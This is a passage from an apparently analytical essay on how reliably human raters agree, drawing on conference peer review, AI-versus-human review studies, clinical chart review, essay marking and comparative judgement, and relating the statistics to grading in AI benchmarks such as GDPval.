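| 10% | 13% | 64% | 7% |
| 23% | 23% | 51% | 15% |
| 50% | 31% | 31% | 31% |

The middle row almost exactly matches the 2021 results. The top row supports a warning by Beygelzimer and colleagues that a more selective conference would be more arbitrary. The committees would disagree on fewer papers overall, but a larger share of the accepted papers would have been accepted by luck.

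A cruder explanation fits the 2014 decisions just as well. Suppose both committees reject the same 80 papers outright and decide the other 86 by separate coin tosses. On average, 21.5 papers would be accepted by both committees and 43 by only one. In reality, 22 papers were accepted by both and 43 by only one. Under this explanation, the weakest papers are certain to be rejected, but no paper is good enough to be certain of acceptance. We can't tell from the decisions alone which explanation is closer to the truth.

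Cortes and Lawrence counted papers' citations seven years after review. Review scores had almost no correlation with citations among accepted papers (0.05), but the correlation was 0.22 among the rejected papers they could trace. They conclude that reviewers were good at identifying poor papers and bad at identifying good ones.

This conclusion is plausible but goes somewhat beyond the evidence. Accepted papers all had fairly high scores, and a narrow range of scores weakens any correlation. Citations also measure influence, which depends on fashion and publicity as well as quality. Of the scores reviewers gave, confidence in their own reviews best predicted citations of accepted papers, with a correlation of 0.25. Cortes and Lawrence suspect that clearly written papers make reviewers more confident and attract more citations.

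They also warn against pursuing consistency for its own sake, since two committees that judged papers by counting references would agree perfectly. When mistakes are unavoidable, they prefer inconsistent ones, because an unfashionable kind of paper rejected by one committee may then be accepted by the next. If a benchmark's graders all undervalue terse work, having a different one of them regrade a terse AI system's work won't correct the error.

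### Scientists rating human and AI reviews

In May 2026, *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* examined the criticisms in peer reviews, because a decision to accept or reject a paper does not show whether the criticisms behind it were sound. Forty-five scientists spent 469 hours rating 2,960 criticisms of 82 papers from *Nature* and its sister journals. The criticisms came from the journals' official reviewers and from three AI systems, which could also read the papers' supplementary files and code.

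The scientists answered up to three questions about each criticism. They first decided whether it was correct and clearly stated. If so, they rated it as significant, marginally significant or not significant. If they rated it at least marginally significant, they then judged whether it came with enough evidence. A criticism that received the best answer to all three questions counted as "fully positive".

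| Reviewer | Correct | Fully positive |
|---|---|---|
| Top-rated human | 92.3% | 48.2% |
| Lowest-rated human | 79.1% | 36.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 86.2% | 60.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 83.7% | 53.1% |
| Gemini 3.0 Pro | 81.9% | 50.2% |

The AI systems made more incorrect criticisms than the best human reviewer, but their correct ones were more often significant. All three systems led on the combined measure, but only GPT-5.2's lead was statistically significant.

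The instructions probably account for some of GPT-5.2's lead. The researchers told the AI systems to make at most five criticisms and to leave out minor ones, whereas human reviewers had no such limit and often listed small corrections. Notes about typing errors, even helpful ones, lower the share of a reviewer's criticisms that count as fully positive. The top-rated humans received more fully positive ratings in total, 544 against 259 for GPT-5.2.

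The scientists also named the best human review of each paper and said which AI reviews matched or exceeded it. GPT-5.2's reviews met that standard in 48.6% of judgments. Because the comparison was with the best of up to three human reviews, a rate below 50% doesn't show that GPT-5.2's reviews were worse than the typical human review. If one AI review and three human reviews were equally good and ties never occurred, the AI review would come first only 25% of the time. Ties would raise that baseline, as Section 4 explained, but the study does not report how many occurred.

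None of these ratings were blinded. The scientists' forms labelled the AI reviews, which would have been recognizable anyway from their fixed format of a claim followed by quotations. Knowing which reviews were AI-generated could have biased the ratings in either direction (Section 2).

### High agreement, low kappa

For 27 of the papers, a second scientist independently rated the same criticisms. The number of criticisms falls from row to row because each question applied only if both scientists had given a suitable answer to the previous one.

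| Question | Criticisms | Raw agreement | Cohen's kappa | Gwet's AC1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct? | 908 | 85.8% | 0.28 | 0.82 |
| How significant? | 743 | 59.9% | 0.31 | 0.44 |
| Enough evidence? | 583 | 88.0% | 0.12 | 0.86 |

Agreement on correctness looks weak by kappa but excellent by AC1, though both are calculated from the same verdicts. Both scientists called 743 of the criticisms correct and 36 incorrect, and they disagreed on 129. Of all their verdicts, 89% were "correct". Kappa can be low when one verdict dominates (see Section 1), which statisticians call the kappa paradox or the prevalence problem.

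The statistician Kilem Gwet designed AC1 to avoid this problem. Its main formula is the same as kappa's, but it defines chance agreement differently. *Intra and Inter-Rater Variability in the Interpretation of White Blood Cell Scintigraphy*, a study of medical scans, gives the definition:

chance agreement = [π₁(1 − π₁) + π₂(1 − π₂) + … ] / (Q − 1)

Q is the number of possible verdicts, and each π is the average share of ratings that give a particular verdict. For correctness, the two definitions lead to these results:

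| | Chance agreement | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Kappa | 0.889² + 0.111² = 0.803 | (0.858 − 0.803) / 0.197 = 0.28 |
| AC1 | 2 × 0.889 × 0.111 = 0.197 | (0.858 − 0.197) / 0.803 = 0.82 |

Kappa's chance agreement is what two scientists would reach if they called 89% of the criticisms correct at random. Gwet assumes instead that chance agreement arises only when raters are unsure and guess. If nearly all verdicts are the same, Gwet's AC1 statistic treats most cases as easy and so attributes little of the agreement to guessing. Gwet argues that chance agreement should never exceed 0.5, according to *A comparison of Cohen's Kappa and Gwet's AC1*. Zec, Soriani and colleagues (2017), in *High Agreement and High Prevalence*, also favour AC1 after comparing the two statistics on quality ratings of 57 clinical trials.

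But lopsided verdicts can come from raters' habits as well as from easy cases. Two scientists who each marked a random 89% of the criticisms as correct, without reading them, would agree 80% of the time. Their kappa would be zero, but their AC1 would be 0.75, not far below the 0.82 in the study. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* calls 0.82 "almost perfect", using Landis and Koch's scale for kappa. *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies* warns that this scale is inappropriate for AC1 because the two statistics aren't comparable.

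Agreement is more informative when calculated separately for each verdict. When one scientist called a criticism correct, the other agreed 92% of the time, compared with only 36% when the first called it incorrect. One scientist's verdicts may therefore be enough to tell an editor whether most criticisms are sound, but they are less reliable for identifying the unsound ones.

Scientists also agreed more about the correctness of AI criticisms than of human ones, though the difference is small when measured by AC1. AC1 was 0.81 for human criticisms and 0.84 for AI ones, but kappa was 0.12 and 0.47. These figures imply that when one scientist called a human criticism incorrect, the other agreed about 20% of the time, compared with about 54% for AI criticisms. The AI systems' mistakes may have been easier to confirm. For example, Claude criticised a paper on air pollution for not correcting for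 a known bias, and a scientist replied with the line numbers of the correction. But shared suspicion of the labelled AI criticisms could also have raised agreement (Section 2).

### Correctness and significance

Raw agreement was 26 percentage points lower on significance than on correctness. Part of the gap arises because scientists had three options for significance and two for correctness, and random choices match less often when there are more options. Agreement on significance was slightly higher than on correctness when measured by kappa, which corrects for chance, but still far lower when measured by AC1.

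The two questions also call for different kinds of judgment. Scientists can often tell whether a figure lacks error bars by looking at it, but they have to decide how much the missing error bars matter. GPT-5.2 criticised a particle physics paper for leaving out details that outsiders would need to reproduce the analysis. The scientist who rated this criticism agreed that the details were missing but called the complaint irrelevant, because researchers at CERN normally keep such material internal. Someone who thinks CERN ought to publish more could accept the same facts and rate the criticism as significant.

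The researchers gave the scientists no training, so some of the disagreement may reflect different readings of the instructions. Examples of significant and marginal criticisms might have reduced that disagreement. For correctness, the scientists had to choose "Not Correct" if they had even a slight doubt, and some people doubt more readily than others.

AI raters agreed with each other on significance far more often than the scientists did. Three AI models rated the significance of the 908 criticisms. Any two of them gave the same rating 85% to 89% of the time, but they agreed with the scientists only 54% to 65% of the time. The models evidently share a standard of significance that differs from the scientists', but their agreement does not show which standard is better.

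### What applies to graded deliverables

The most useful lesson for GDPval is to separate questions of fact from questions of importance. A grader's preference for one tax memo over another depends on both what the grader noticed and how much the grader thought it mattered. If graders also listed the errors they found, organisers could see whether two who disagreed had noticed different errors or weighed the same errors differently. Cortes and Lawrence similarly propose that conference reviewers score qualities such as clarity and originality separately, and that the committee decide in advance how to combine the scores.

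The NeurIPS design would also work for benchmarks. OpenAI could give a tenth of GDPval's tasks to a second set of graders who have no contact with the first, then report how many majority verdicts change. This would measure the consistency of the published result, which combines the judgments of all the graders on a task, whereas the 70.8% figure measures how often two individual graders agree.

The finding that half of the accepted papers would change depends on the conference's low acceptance rate, so it does not apply to pairwise grading, where a grader has no quota and can prefer the AI deliverable in every comparison. For an AI system close to parity, the row for a 50% acceptance rate is a better guide than the row for 23%, and acceptances and rejections are equally likely to change.

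NeurIPS reviewers also score each paper separately, so a paper can be rejected because it had a harsh reviewer. Pairwise comparison largely avoids this problem (Section 1), but differences in harshness accounted for only 9% of the variation in NeurIPS scores. Reviewers' opinions about particular papers accounted for five times as much, and pairwise comparison would not remove them.

Beygelzimer and colleagues point to evidence that co-authors ranking their own joint papers disagree about which of two is better roughly a third of the time. These co-authors were not blinded and had presumably read both papers carefully, yet they agreed about as often as GDPval's graders.

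## Clinical chart review

In clinical chart review, a physician reads the record of a patient's treatment and judges whether the care was adequate, whether it injured the patient, or whether better care would have prevented a death. Hospitals use these reviews to find poor care, and researchers use them to estimate how many patients die from medical errors. Unlike a conference reviewer, the physician usually knows the outcome.

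In an implicit review, the physician gives an overall judgment. In an explicit review, the reviewer checks the record against set criteria, such as whether a patient with pneumonia received antibiotics promptly. Many studies use a compromise called structured implicit review, in which physicians follow guidelines and answer standard questions but still rely on their own opinion. Explicit review, like a rubric, can miss problems that its criteria don't cover. For example, a patient could receive every treatment on the list and still die of a complication that the list doesn't mention.

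### How often physicians agree

In a 1992 review, Goldman found an average weighted kappa of 0.31 for physicians' assessments of care, according to *An instrument for quality assurance in work capacity evaluation*. In a later review, Lilford and colleagues found kappas from 0.32 to 0.70.

Localio and colleagues (1996), in *Identifying adverse events caused by medical care*, analysed 7,533 pairs of reviews in which 127 physicians checked New York hospital records for adverse events, meaning injuries caused at least partly by medical care. Both physicians found an adverse event in 757 cases, but in 971 they disagreed sharply about whether one had occurred. If one physician in each sharp disagreement found an adverse event and the other didn't, then when one physician found an adverse event, the other did too at most 61% of the time.

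Agreement was highest for wound infections and lowest for failures to diagnose or treat, which leave less trace in the record because they are omissions. Physicians also had very different thresholds for finding an adverse event. Even after Localio and colleagues adjusted for differences between the records, some physicians found at least slight evidence of one in 9.9% of cases and others in as many as 43.7%.

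Thomas and colleagues (2002) compared three independent sets of reviews of 500 records from Utah and Colorado. Agreement (kappa) was 0.40 to 0.41 on whether an adverse event had occurred, but only 0.19 to 0.23 on whether it involved negligence. *Adverse event detection by medical record review is reproducible* describes a hospital committee that reviewed the same deaths twice. Its verdicts were fairly consistent on whether an adverse event had occurred, but much less consistent on whether it was preventable. The committee also found more adverse events the second time, so a changed verdict doesn't always mean that a reviewer was careless or fickle.

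Manaseki-Holland, Lilford and colleagues (2019), in *Ranking Hospitals Based on Preventable Hospital Death Rates*, collected 23 studies. For a single review of whether a death was preventable, kappa ranged from 0.10 to 0.50. Some of the studies measured agreement on the preventability of deaths and others on that of adverse events in general:

| Records | Reviews compared | Reliability of preventability judgments |
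|---|---|---|
| New York, 1984 | 318 cases | 0.24 |
| Australia, 1992 | 6,200 cases | 0.33 |
| US veterans' hospitals, 1994–95 | 383 reviews of 111 deaths | 0.34 |
| Canada, 2000 | A random 10% of cases | 0.69 |
| France, 2004 | 58 cases | 0.31 |

The Canadian figure is the exception. The French figure has a confidence interval from 0.05 to 0.57, so it is weak evidence of whether French physicians were more or less consistent than the others.

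Better procedures have not solved the problem. *Avoidability of hospital deaths and association with hospital-wide mortality ratios*, a national review of deaths in England, found only moderate reliability between two reviewers, even though reviewers were trained, used a standard form and could ask experts for advice. *Reviewing deaths in British and US hospitals* (Manaseki-Holland, Lilford and colleagues, 2016) compared a five-point scale of preventability with one from 0 to 100 and found reliability of about 0.2 to 0.3 with either.

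### Where the disagreement comes from

Comparing two records instead of scoring each one would remove differences in harshness (Section 1). Hofer and colleagues (2004), in *Profiling quality of care*, provide the figures needed to estimate how much this would help. They divided the variation in physicians' ratings of care into three parts:

| Source of variation | High blood pressure | Chronic lung disease | Diabetes | Acute problems |
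|---|---|---|---|---|
| Differences between patients' care | 46% | 26% | 46% | 16% |
| Reviewers' harshness or leniency | 9% | 30% | 18% | 20% |
| Everything else | 44% | 44% | 36% | 64% |

The first row shows the reliability of a single rating. If all reviewers were equally harsh, reliability for chronic lung disease would rise from 0.26 to 26 / (26 + 44), or about 0.37. For acute problems it would rise only from 0.16 to 0.20, because reviewers disagree mostly about particular records. How much pairwise comparison helps therefore depends on the kind of work, and a benchmark that covers 44 occupations may gain a lot in some and little in others.

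### Counting preventable deaths

In 1999, the Institute of Medicine, a US advisory body, reported that medical errors killed 44,000 to 98,000 Americans a year. The estimate came from chart reviews in New York and in Utah and Colorado. Two years later, Rodney Hayward and Timothy Hofer challenged it using reviews of 111 deaths at veterans' hospitals (see the first table).

Their raw results were similar to earlier ones. According to KFF Health News' *JAMA Report Says IOM Medical Errors Study Overestimated Number of Deadly Mistakes*, the physicians judged that optimal care could have prevented 22.7% of the deaths, and called 6% "probably or definitely preventable". But in almost every case where one physician blamed an error, most of the others disagreed. When Hayward and Hofer modelled the variation between reviewers and counted only patients who would have survived in good condition for another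 three months, the estimate fell to 0.5% of deaths.

Because preventable deaths are rare, reviewers' errors can inflate the estimated share of deaths that were preventable, just as graders' errors raise a weak AI system's win rate (Section 3). Suppose 30 of 1,000 deaths were preventable, and a reviewer correctly identifies 24 of them but also wrongly judges 36 of the other 970 to be preventable. The reported rate is then 6%, twice the true rate. A second, equally accurate reviewer would agree on only about a third of the deaths the first judged preventable, and kappa would be 0.30, close to what real reviewers achieve.

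The same figures are also compatible with a much higher true rate. If 17.5% of deaths were preventable, and reviewers noticed only 34% of those but never wrongly blamed care, they would still report 6% with a kappa of 0.30. Agreement figures alone can't distinguish false accusations from missed errors, and correcting for false accusations lowers the estimated rate while correcting for missed errors raises it. Treating the average opinion as the truth means accepting the view of the majority who saw no error, although the experiments in Section 7 show that most reviewers can miss a real one.

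Lucian Leape, who had worked on the New York study, criticized Hayward and Hofer's result in *How Many Medical Error Deaths Are There Really?* (2001). He pointed out that 6% of 111 deaths is about seven patients, a very small basis for a national estimate. Only 62 patients had more than one review, and the number of reviews per patient ranged from one to 14. He also considered the three-month condition irrelevant, since the purpose of studying errors is to protect the next patient. The condition also accounts for an unknown part of the fall from 6% to 0.5%, so the fall doesn't measure the effect of reviewer disagreement alone.

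In *The prevalence of potentially preventable deaths in an acute care hospital*, Kobewka, van Walraven and colleagues (2017) collected four reviews of each death and used a different model to infer from the pattern of ratings which deaths were possibly preventable. They classified 8.4% of deaths this way, even though the reliability of a single review was only 0.14. "Possibly preventable" is a looser standard than Hayward and Hofer's, so the two estimates don't directly conflict.

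### The same care with a different outcome

Caplan, Posner and Cheney (1991), in *Effect of outcome on physician judgments of appropriateness of care*, asked 112 anesthesiologists to judge the care in 21 cases in which anesthesia had gone wrong. The researchers wrote a second version of each case, changing only the severity of the outcome. If the real patient had recovered, the patient in the second version suffered permanent injury, and vice versa. Physicians were about 30% more likely to call the care substandard when the outcome was severe.

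Baron and Hershey (1988) observed outcome bias in judgments of medical decisions and monetary gambles. People rated the thinking behind a decision as better when the decision had turned out well. Those who were asked said that outcomes should not affect such ratings, but their own ratings still showed the effect.

Agreement figures would not reveal this bias, because reviewers who know the outcome can share the bias (Section 1). Caplan and colleagues could detect it because they varied the outcome and held the care constant.

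A commentary on PSNet, a US government website about patient safety, recommends hiding the outcome from reviewers. This is hard in a study of deaths, although researchers could cut each record off at the start of the crisis and mix in records of patients who survived. Outcomes can't influence GDPval's graders, because no client used the deliverables. But knowing the outcome could easily bias grades in a benchmark built from real work, for example if lawyers graded a brief knowing that its side had lost the case.

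Leape suspected that the reviewers in the veterans' study shared a different bias. By 2001, physicians had read that errors killed tens of thousands of patients, and in his experience most didn't believe the figures or want to believe them. He doesn't provide data on this bias, and the study's low estimate is not evidence for it.

### When reviewers discuss a case

Hofer and colleagues tested in 2000 whether discussion reduces disagreement between reviewers. Pairs of physicians reviewed records separately, discussed their differences and then rated the records again. Discussion brought the two members of a pair closer together but did not improve reliability across pairs, as physicians from different pairs still disagreed about the same record about as much as before.

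Each pair of physicians seems to have settled on its own answer during discussion, perhaps because the more confident physician persuaded the other. Agreement across pairs did not rise. It would have risen if discussion had mainly corrected mistakes, because every pair would have moved toward the same answer. The opinions of two reviewers who have discussed a case are therefore closer to one independent opinion than to two.

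This qualifies the case in Section 7 for letting graders share the errors they find. Sharing should help more when an error is easy to confirm, like a wrong total, than when graders have to judge how serious a delay in treatment was. To find out whether sharing helps, organisers would have to compare panels that had no contact with each other.

Sending disagreements to a senior expert has a similar drawback. Every case gets a single verdict, but the verdict on a disputed case may depend on which expert gave it. *Standard Elements in Studies of Adverse Events and Medical Error (SESAME)*, reporting guidance from September 2026, includes an example of a study that used this procedure.

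### How many reviewers are enough?

Section 1's formula for the reliability of an average, R = kρ / (1 + (k − 1)ρ), is called the Spearman-Brown formula. Solving it for k gives the number of reviewers needed to reach a target reliability R when a single reviewer has reliability ρ:

k = R(1 − ρ) / (ρ(1 − R))

With Goldman's average of 0.31, reaching a target of 0.8 would require nine reviewers per record, because k = (0.8 × 0.69) / (0.31 × 0.2) = 8.9.

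| Reliability of one reviewer | Reviewers for 0.7 | Reviewers for 0.8 | Reviewers for 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.14 | 15 | 25 | 56 |
| 0.31 | 6 | 9 | 21 |
| 0.35 | 5 | 8 | 17 |
| 0.57 | 2 | 4 | 7 |

Manaseki-Holland and colleagues conclude that with a kappa of 0.35, a hospital would need 8 to 17 reviews of a single case before changing procedures or punishing anyone over it. The rough estimates of 0.29 to 0.41 in Section 2 imply that GDPval would need six to ten graders per deliverable, instead of three, to reach a reliability of 0.8 for each one.

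The formula applies to averaged ratings, not to majority votes (Section 3), and it assumes that reviewers work independently. Seventeen reviewers who all knew that a patient had died could reach a reliability of 0.9 and still be too harsh.

Ranking hospitals is a different problem, because each hospital's average combines reviews of many deaths. *Ranking hospitals on avoidable death rates derived from retrospective case record review* (Abel and Lyratzopoulos, 2015) argued that a British government plan to review 2,000 deaths a year was unsuitable for ranking English hospitals, partly because reviewers can't reliably tell whether any one death was avoidable. Manaseki-Holland and colleagues estimate, from the little evidence available on how much hospitals differ, that 200 to 300 reviews per hospital could be necessary. The plan would have provided 20 per hospital if divided among 100 hospitals.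 AI systems are easier to rank when the differences between them are larger, as they were between GPT-4o and Claude Opus 4.1 in GDPval.

### An AI audiologist and four raters

*A bilingual AI audiologist built through rubric-guided closed-loop engineering outperforms human audiologists* (Li, Mo and colleagues, September 2026) shows how a study can reach a firm conclusion with moderately reliable raters. An AI system and 17 practising audiologists held text consultations with simulated patients. Each of the 58 cases, 30 in Chinese and 28 in English, had one AI consultation and one human one. Some of the four raters had also supplied consultations, so the ratings were not fully independent of the human side of the comparison, although none rated their own consultations.

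Two raters separately scored each transcript on a 21-item rubric, without knowing whether a person or an AI system had conducted it. The main result was that the AI system averaged 4.30 on a 5-point scale, while the audiologists averaged 2.96. The AI system scored higher in all 58 cases.

The reliability of a single rater was 0.57. For the average of two raters, the Spearman-Brown formula gives (2 × 0.57) / (1 + 0.57) = 0.73, the figure Li and colleagues report.

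The conclusion can hold despite this because it concerns an average over 58 cases and the gap is large. The difference between the AI and human scores had a standard deviation of about 0.73 across cases, so the average difference has a standard error of 0.73 / √58, or about 0.10. The measured gap of 1.35 is about 14 times that standard error. Harsh raters don't explain the gap, because when the same rater scored both consultations for a case, the AI system's score was higher in 107 of 115 pairs, equal in three and lower in five. All four raters favoured the AI system on average, and the gap stayed between 1.10 and 1.60 whichever rater Li and colleagues left out.

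However, the 0.73 is a poor guide to how well the raters could tell one audiologist's work from another's, because it covers AI and human consultations together. The published averages and standard deviations imply that the gap between the two groups makes up about 61% of the variation in the two-rater scores, which leaves 39% within the groups. If 73% of the total variation is real, real differences within the groups make up only 12% of the total. The reliability within groups is then 12/39, or about 0.31, for two raters and 0.18 for one. This rough estimate suggests that the raters agreed mainly on which group was better and much less on which consultations within a group were better.

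Four raters are also too few to show what audiologists in general would think. If a quarter of the profession preferred the human consultations on average, four randomly chosen raters would all favour the AI system 32% of the time, and these four were not a random sample. The gap in their scores ranged from 0.64 to 2.34 points. The rater with the largest gap scored only Chinese consultations, and without that rater the gap for Chinese cases falls from 1.75 to about 1.3. Li and colleagues acknowledge that they can't tell whether this rater was unusually severe or, as a native speaker, noticed more.

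The study's most serious weakness is its rubric, which adding more raters would not fix. Li and colleagues also used the rubric's 21 items to develop the AI system. After each practice consultation, another model scored the transcript on the rubric and extracted lessons, which became 19 rules for the system to follow. One rule corresponds to the item on checking the patient's understanding, and another to the item on responding to emotions. The human audiologists never saw the rubric. The largest gap, 1.92 points, was for giving patients practical help such as a written plan, which a competent audiologist might not think to type out for a simulated patient. The AI system had no significant advantage in avoiding invented information.

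Li and colleagues also list several of the 19 rules that clinicians would have to revise before anyone used the system with patients. One discourages urgent referral for a new or sudden symptom if a specialist has already examined the patient, even if the patient is getting worse. Yet the raters judged the AI system better than the audiologists at deciding when to refer. Both raters marked referral as inappropriate in 17 of the human consultations and only one of the AI system's. The rule may seldom have mattered in these 58 cases. If so, even perfectly reliable raters could not have discovered the danger from the transcripts.

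## Essay marking

Researchers measured disagreement between people marking schoolwork long before anyone measured it between chart reviewers. In 1912, Daniel Starch and Edward Elliott sent copies of two English examination papers to 200 American high schools for teachers to mark out of 100. In the 142 replies they analysed, marks for the same paper differed by as much as 35 or 40 points, according to Brimi (2011) in *Reliability of Grading High School Work in English*. The pupil's own teacher had passed one of the papers, but 22 of the other teachers failed it.

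The range exaggerates ordinary disagreement because it depends on the two most extreme of the 142 teachers. *A Century of Grading Research* (Brookhart, Guskey and colleagues, 2016), which reviews early grading research, lists probable errors of 4.0 and 4.8 points for the two papers, so about half of the marks lay within 4 or 5 points of the middle. If the marks followed a bell curve, two randomly chosen teachers would differ by less than 6 or 7 points half of the time, yet 142 teachers would still produce a range of 30 to 40 points.

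Starch and Elliott expected marks to be more consistent in mathematics, but the marks for a geometry paper had a probable error of 7.5. One of their explanations, according to Meadows and Billington, was that some teachers took the script's poor appearance into account and others ignored it.

In 1913, Starch had ten instructors mark ten English papers and divided the total probable error of 5.4 points by source:

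| Source of disagreement | Points |
|---|---|
| Inability to tell papers of similar merit apart | 2.2 |
| Different weights for content, form and other qualities | 2.1 |
| Harsher or more lenient teachers | 1.0 |
| Different standards between schools | Almost 0 |

The first three rows correspond roughly to random error, taste and harshness. Comparing papers instead of scoring them would mainly remove harshness, which is less than a fifth of the total.

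Early researchers also collected repeat verdicts from the same markers, which GDPval lacks. Brookhart and colleagues describe a 1925 study in which 30 English teachers marked five compositions twice, two months apart. A fifth of the compositions went from pass to fail or the reverse. In a 1930 study, 61 teachers marked history and geography answers twice, 11 weeks apart, and the estimated reliability was only 0.25 to 0.51. At least some of the disagreement between markers therefore comes from each marker's own inconsistency rather than from differences in taste.

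Some early studies found much better agreement. In 1930, Shriner had 25 English teachers mark 25 examinations, and a typical teacher's marks correlated at 0.917 with the group's average. This implies a correlation of about 0.83 between two teachers.

In *Factors in Judgments of Writing Ability*, Diederich, French and Carlton (1961) gave 300 papers by college freshmen to 53 readers, including English teachers, scientists, editors, lawyers and business executives. They deliberately left the grading uncontrolled to see how opinions differed. The correlation between readers' grades was only 0.31. 94% of the papers received at least seven of the nine possible grades, and no paper received fewer than five. The large number of readers partly explains this spread, but not the low correlation. The researchers found five "schools of thought" about good writing, but more than half of the variation in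 grades was random or peculiar to one reader.

### Training, double marking and adjudication

Examination boards try to make markers apply the same standard. Senior examiners choose sample answers, often called anchor scripts, and agree on a mark for each. Markers practise on these scripts before they start. Greatorex, Sutch and colleagues (2019), in *Investigating a new method for standardising essay marking using levels-based mark schemes*, call this procedure standardisation. The idea existed by 1922, when a letter in Dartmouth Alumni Magazine's *Letters to the Editor* described examination readers who worked together for several days "under the eyes of vigilant chiefs" and read every borderline paper twice.

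Boards also check examiners while they are marking. *How effective is fast and automated feedback to examiners* explains that supervisors re-mark a sample of each examiner's scripts, and that each examination has a "tolerance" around the principal examiner's mark. In many examinations, an examiner who marks outside it can't continue. This makes marks more consistent, partly because boards treat the principal examiner's taste as correct.

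In double marking, two people mark each script. The second marker must not see the first mark, or the two marks won't be independent. For this reason, *Agreement between outcomes from different double marking models* removed all marks and annotations from its scripts. If single readers correlate at 0.31, as they did in Diederich and colleagues' study, the average of two readers' marks has a reliability of only 0.47. Many boards therefore add adjudication, in which a senior examiner decides the mark when the first two are too far apart.

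Training does not guarantee that markers agree. Brimi gave one essay to 90 teachers from a single American school district, each with at least 18 hours of training in judging seven traits of writing, such as organisation and word choice. The 73 teachers who marked it out of 100 gave it anything from 50 to 96. They had been trained on the same traits, but each chose how many points a trait was worth. The essay also argued that abortion should be illegal, and Brimi acknowledges that teachers' own views may have affected the marks.

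Standardising marking can also make it more reliable but less valid. Brimi describes Kahn's study of 15 English teachers who wrote a common rubric and exchanged papers to keep their marking fair. Kahn objected that the rubric mostly rewarded a rigid five-paragraph structure instead of persuasive ideas.

### Comparative judgement in schools

In comparative judgement, teachers compare essays in pairs instead of using a mark scheme, and a Bradley-Terry model turns their choices into a scale. Alastair Pollitt developed the method for school assessment, and the British company No More Marking provides software that schools use to run it.

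*Examining the reliability of Adaptive Comparative Judgement (ACJ) as an assessment tool* (Kimbell, 2021) describes an early large trial in which 28 judges compared 357 portfolios of pupils' design work. They made 3,416 judgements, covering less than 6% of the possible pairs, so each portfolio appeared in about 19 comparisons.

The usual measure of whether there have been enough comparisons is scale separation reliability (SSR), the estimated share of the spread in scores that reflects real differences:

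SSR = (variance of estimated qualities − average squared standard error) / variance of estimated qualities

The standard errors come from the model. If an essay has probability p of winning a comparison, that comparison contributes p(1 − p) units of information, which reaches its maximum of 0.25 when the essays are evenly matched. The squared standard error is roughly 1 divided by the essay's total information. Fourteen evenly matched comparisons give 3.5 units and a squared standard error of 0.29. If the estimated qualities have a variance of 1, the SSR is 0.71.

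This fits a 2019 meta-analysis by Verhavert and colleagues, who found that an SSR of 0.70 takes at least 14 comparisons per script and an SSR of 0.90 takes 37. Each judgement covers two scripts, so 100 essays would need 700 judgements for an SSR of 0.70 and 1,850 for 0.90. At three minutes per judgement, that is 35 hours and about 93 hours of teachers' time, respectively.

Pollitt's adaptive version aims to save time by avoiding pairs whose result is easy to predict. In the trial that Kimbell describes, the first round paired portfolios at random. The next few rounds paired portfolios with the same number of wins, as in a Swiss chess tournament. After that, the software chose pairs in which it estimated that one portfolio was about twice as likely to win as the other. Such a comparison provides about 90% as much information as an even one and is easier for the judge.

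### Why adaptive pairing inflates reliability

*The reliability of Adaptive Comparative Judgment* (Bramley and Wheadon, 2015) showed by simulation that choosing pairs in this way can substantially inflate the SSR, giving values above 0.8 even for random data. Wheadon worked for No More Marking, a comparative judgement company.

For example, suppose 100 essays are equally good and judges decide every comparison by tossing a coin. Some essays will win their first four comparisons by luck. If the software pairs essays at random, it will next compare these essays mostly with ones that have average scores. They will lose about half of the time and drift back toward the middle of the scale.

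If all the essays are equally good and the software pairs them adaptively, early winners are mostly compared with one another. They win half of these comparisons, but keep high ratings because their opponents are also highly rated. Early winners are seldom compared with early losers, so few verdicts can correct the gap between their ratings. The estimated qualities stay spread out while the standard errors shrink with each round. If the estimates end up with a variance of 1.5 and an average squared standard error of 0.3, the SSR is 0.80, although the true reliability is zero.

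Vitello and Bramley (2017), in *The effect of adaptivity on the reliability coefficient in comparative judgement*, found the same problem with real English essays. The adaptive study reported a reliability of 0.97, but reliability was 0.82 when judges compared every essay in a subset with every other. The share of variation due to error was therefore about six times what the adaptive study implied. A separate study without adaptive pairing had a reliability of 0.70, yet its scale correlated slightly better with the principal examiner's marks.

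*Using adaptive comparative judgement to obtain a highly reliable rank order* (Whitehouse and Pollitt, 2012) reported a reliability of 0.97 for 564 geography essays and 23 judges. The judges may have been very consistent, but a much less reliable ranking could also have produced that figure.

Kimbell reports that the software company behind the adaptive system investigated the problem and changed its algorithm. A more direct safeguard is to have two separate panels judge the same essays, each with its own pairings, and correlate the two scales. Panels that judged at random would produce unrelated scales, even if each scale had a high SSR.

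The same caution applies to any ranking of AI systems that uses earlier verdicts to choose the next pair. The risk is greatest when there are many competitors with a few comparisons each, as with school essays. Early luck matters much less on a leaderboard with thousands of votes per system. GDPval avoids the problem because its pairings don't depend on earlier results.

### From counting features to reading essays

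Ellis Page's Project Essay Grade, from 1966, was the first well-known program for marking essays. It used features that a computer could count as stand-ins for good writing, and regression to find the weights that best predicted human marks. An invented formula of this kind is

predicted mark = 0.006 × words + 0.5 × average word length − 0.1 × errors per 100 words

The formula would give a score of 3.8 to a 300-word essay with an average word length of 4.6 letters and 3 errors per 100 words, but it has no term for whether the argument makes sense.

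Later programs measured more features of an essay. Intelligent Essay Assessor used a statistical technique called latent semantic analysis to estimate how similar texts are in meaning. E-rater, from the American testing organisation ETS, added measures of grammar and organisation. Unlike these systems, a large language model can mark an essay from a written rubric without training on essays that people have already marked.

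Developers usually compare machine and human marks with quadratic weighted kappa (QWK). It works like the weighted kappa in Section 1, except that the penalty grows with the square of the difference, so a two-mark disagreement counts four times as much as a one-mark disagreement:

QWK = 1 − (average squared difference between the two sets of marks) / (average squared difference expected if the marks were unrelated)

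Suppose a program and a teacher mark the same 100 essays on a scale of 1 to 6. They agree on 60, differ by one mark on 36 and by two marks on 4. The average squared difference is (36 × 1 + 4 × 4) / 100 = 0.52. If both sets of marks have the same average and a standard deviation of 1, unrelated marks would have an average squared difference of 2. QWK is then 1 − 0.52/2, or 0.74.

When two sets of marks have the same average and spread, QWK equals their correlation. It therefore shows how closely a program's marks follow human marks, but not which qualities of the essay produced them.

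### Matching human marks by counting words

Mark Shermis and Ben Hamner reported in a widely publicised study that commercial essay-marking programs agreed with human marks about as well as human markers did. In 2014, Les Perelman, a former director of writing at MIT, argued in response that the programs could match human marks largely because they rewarded length.

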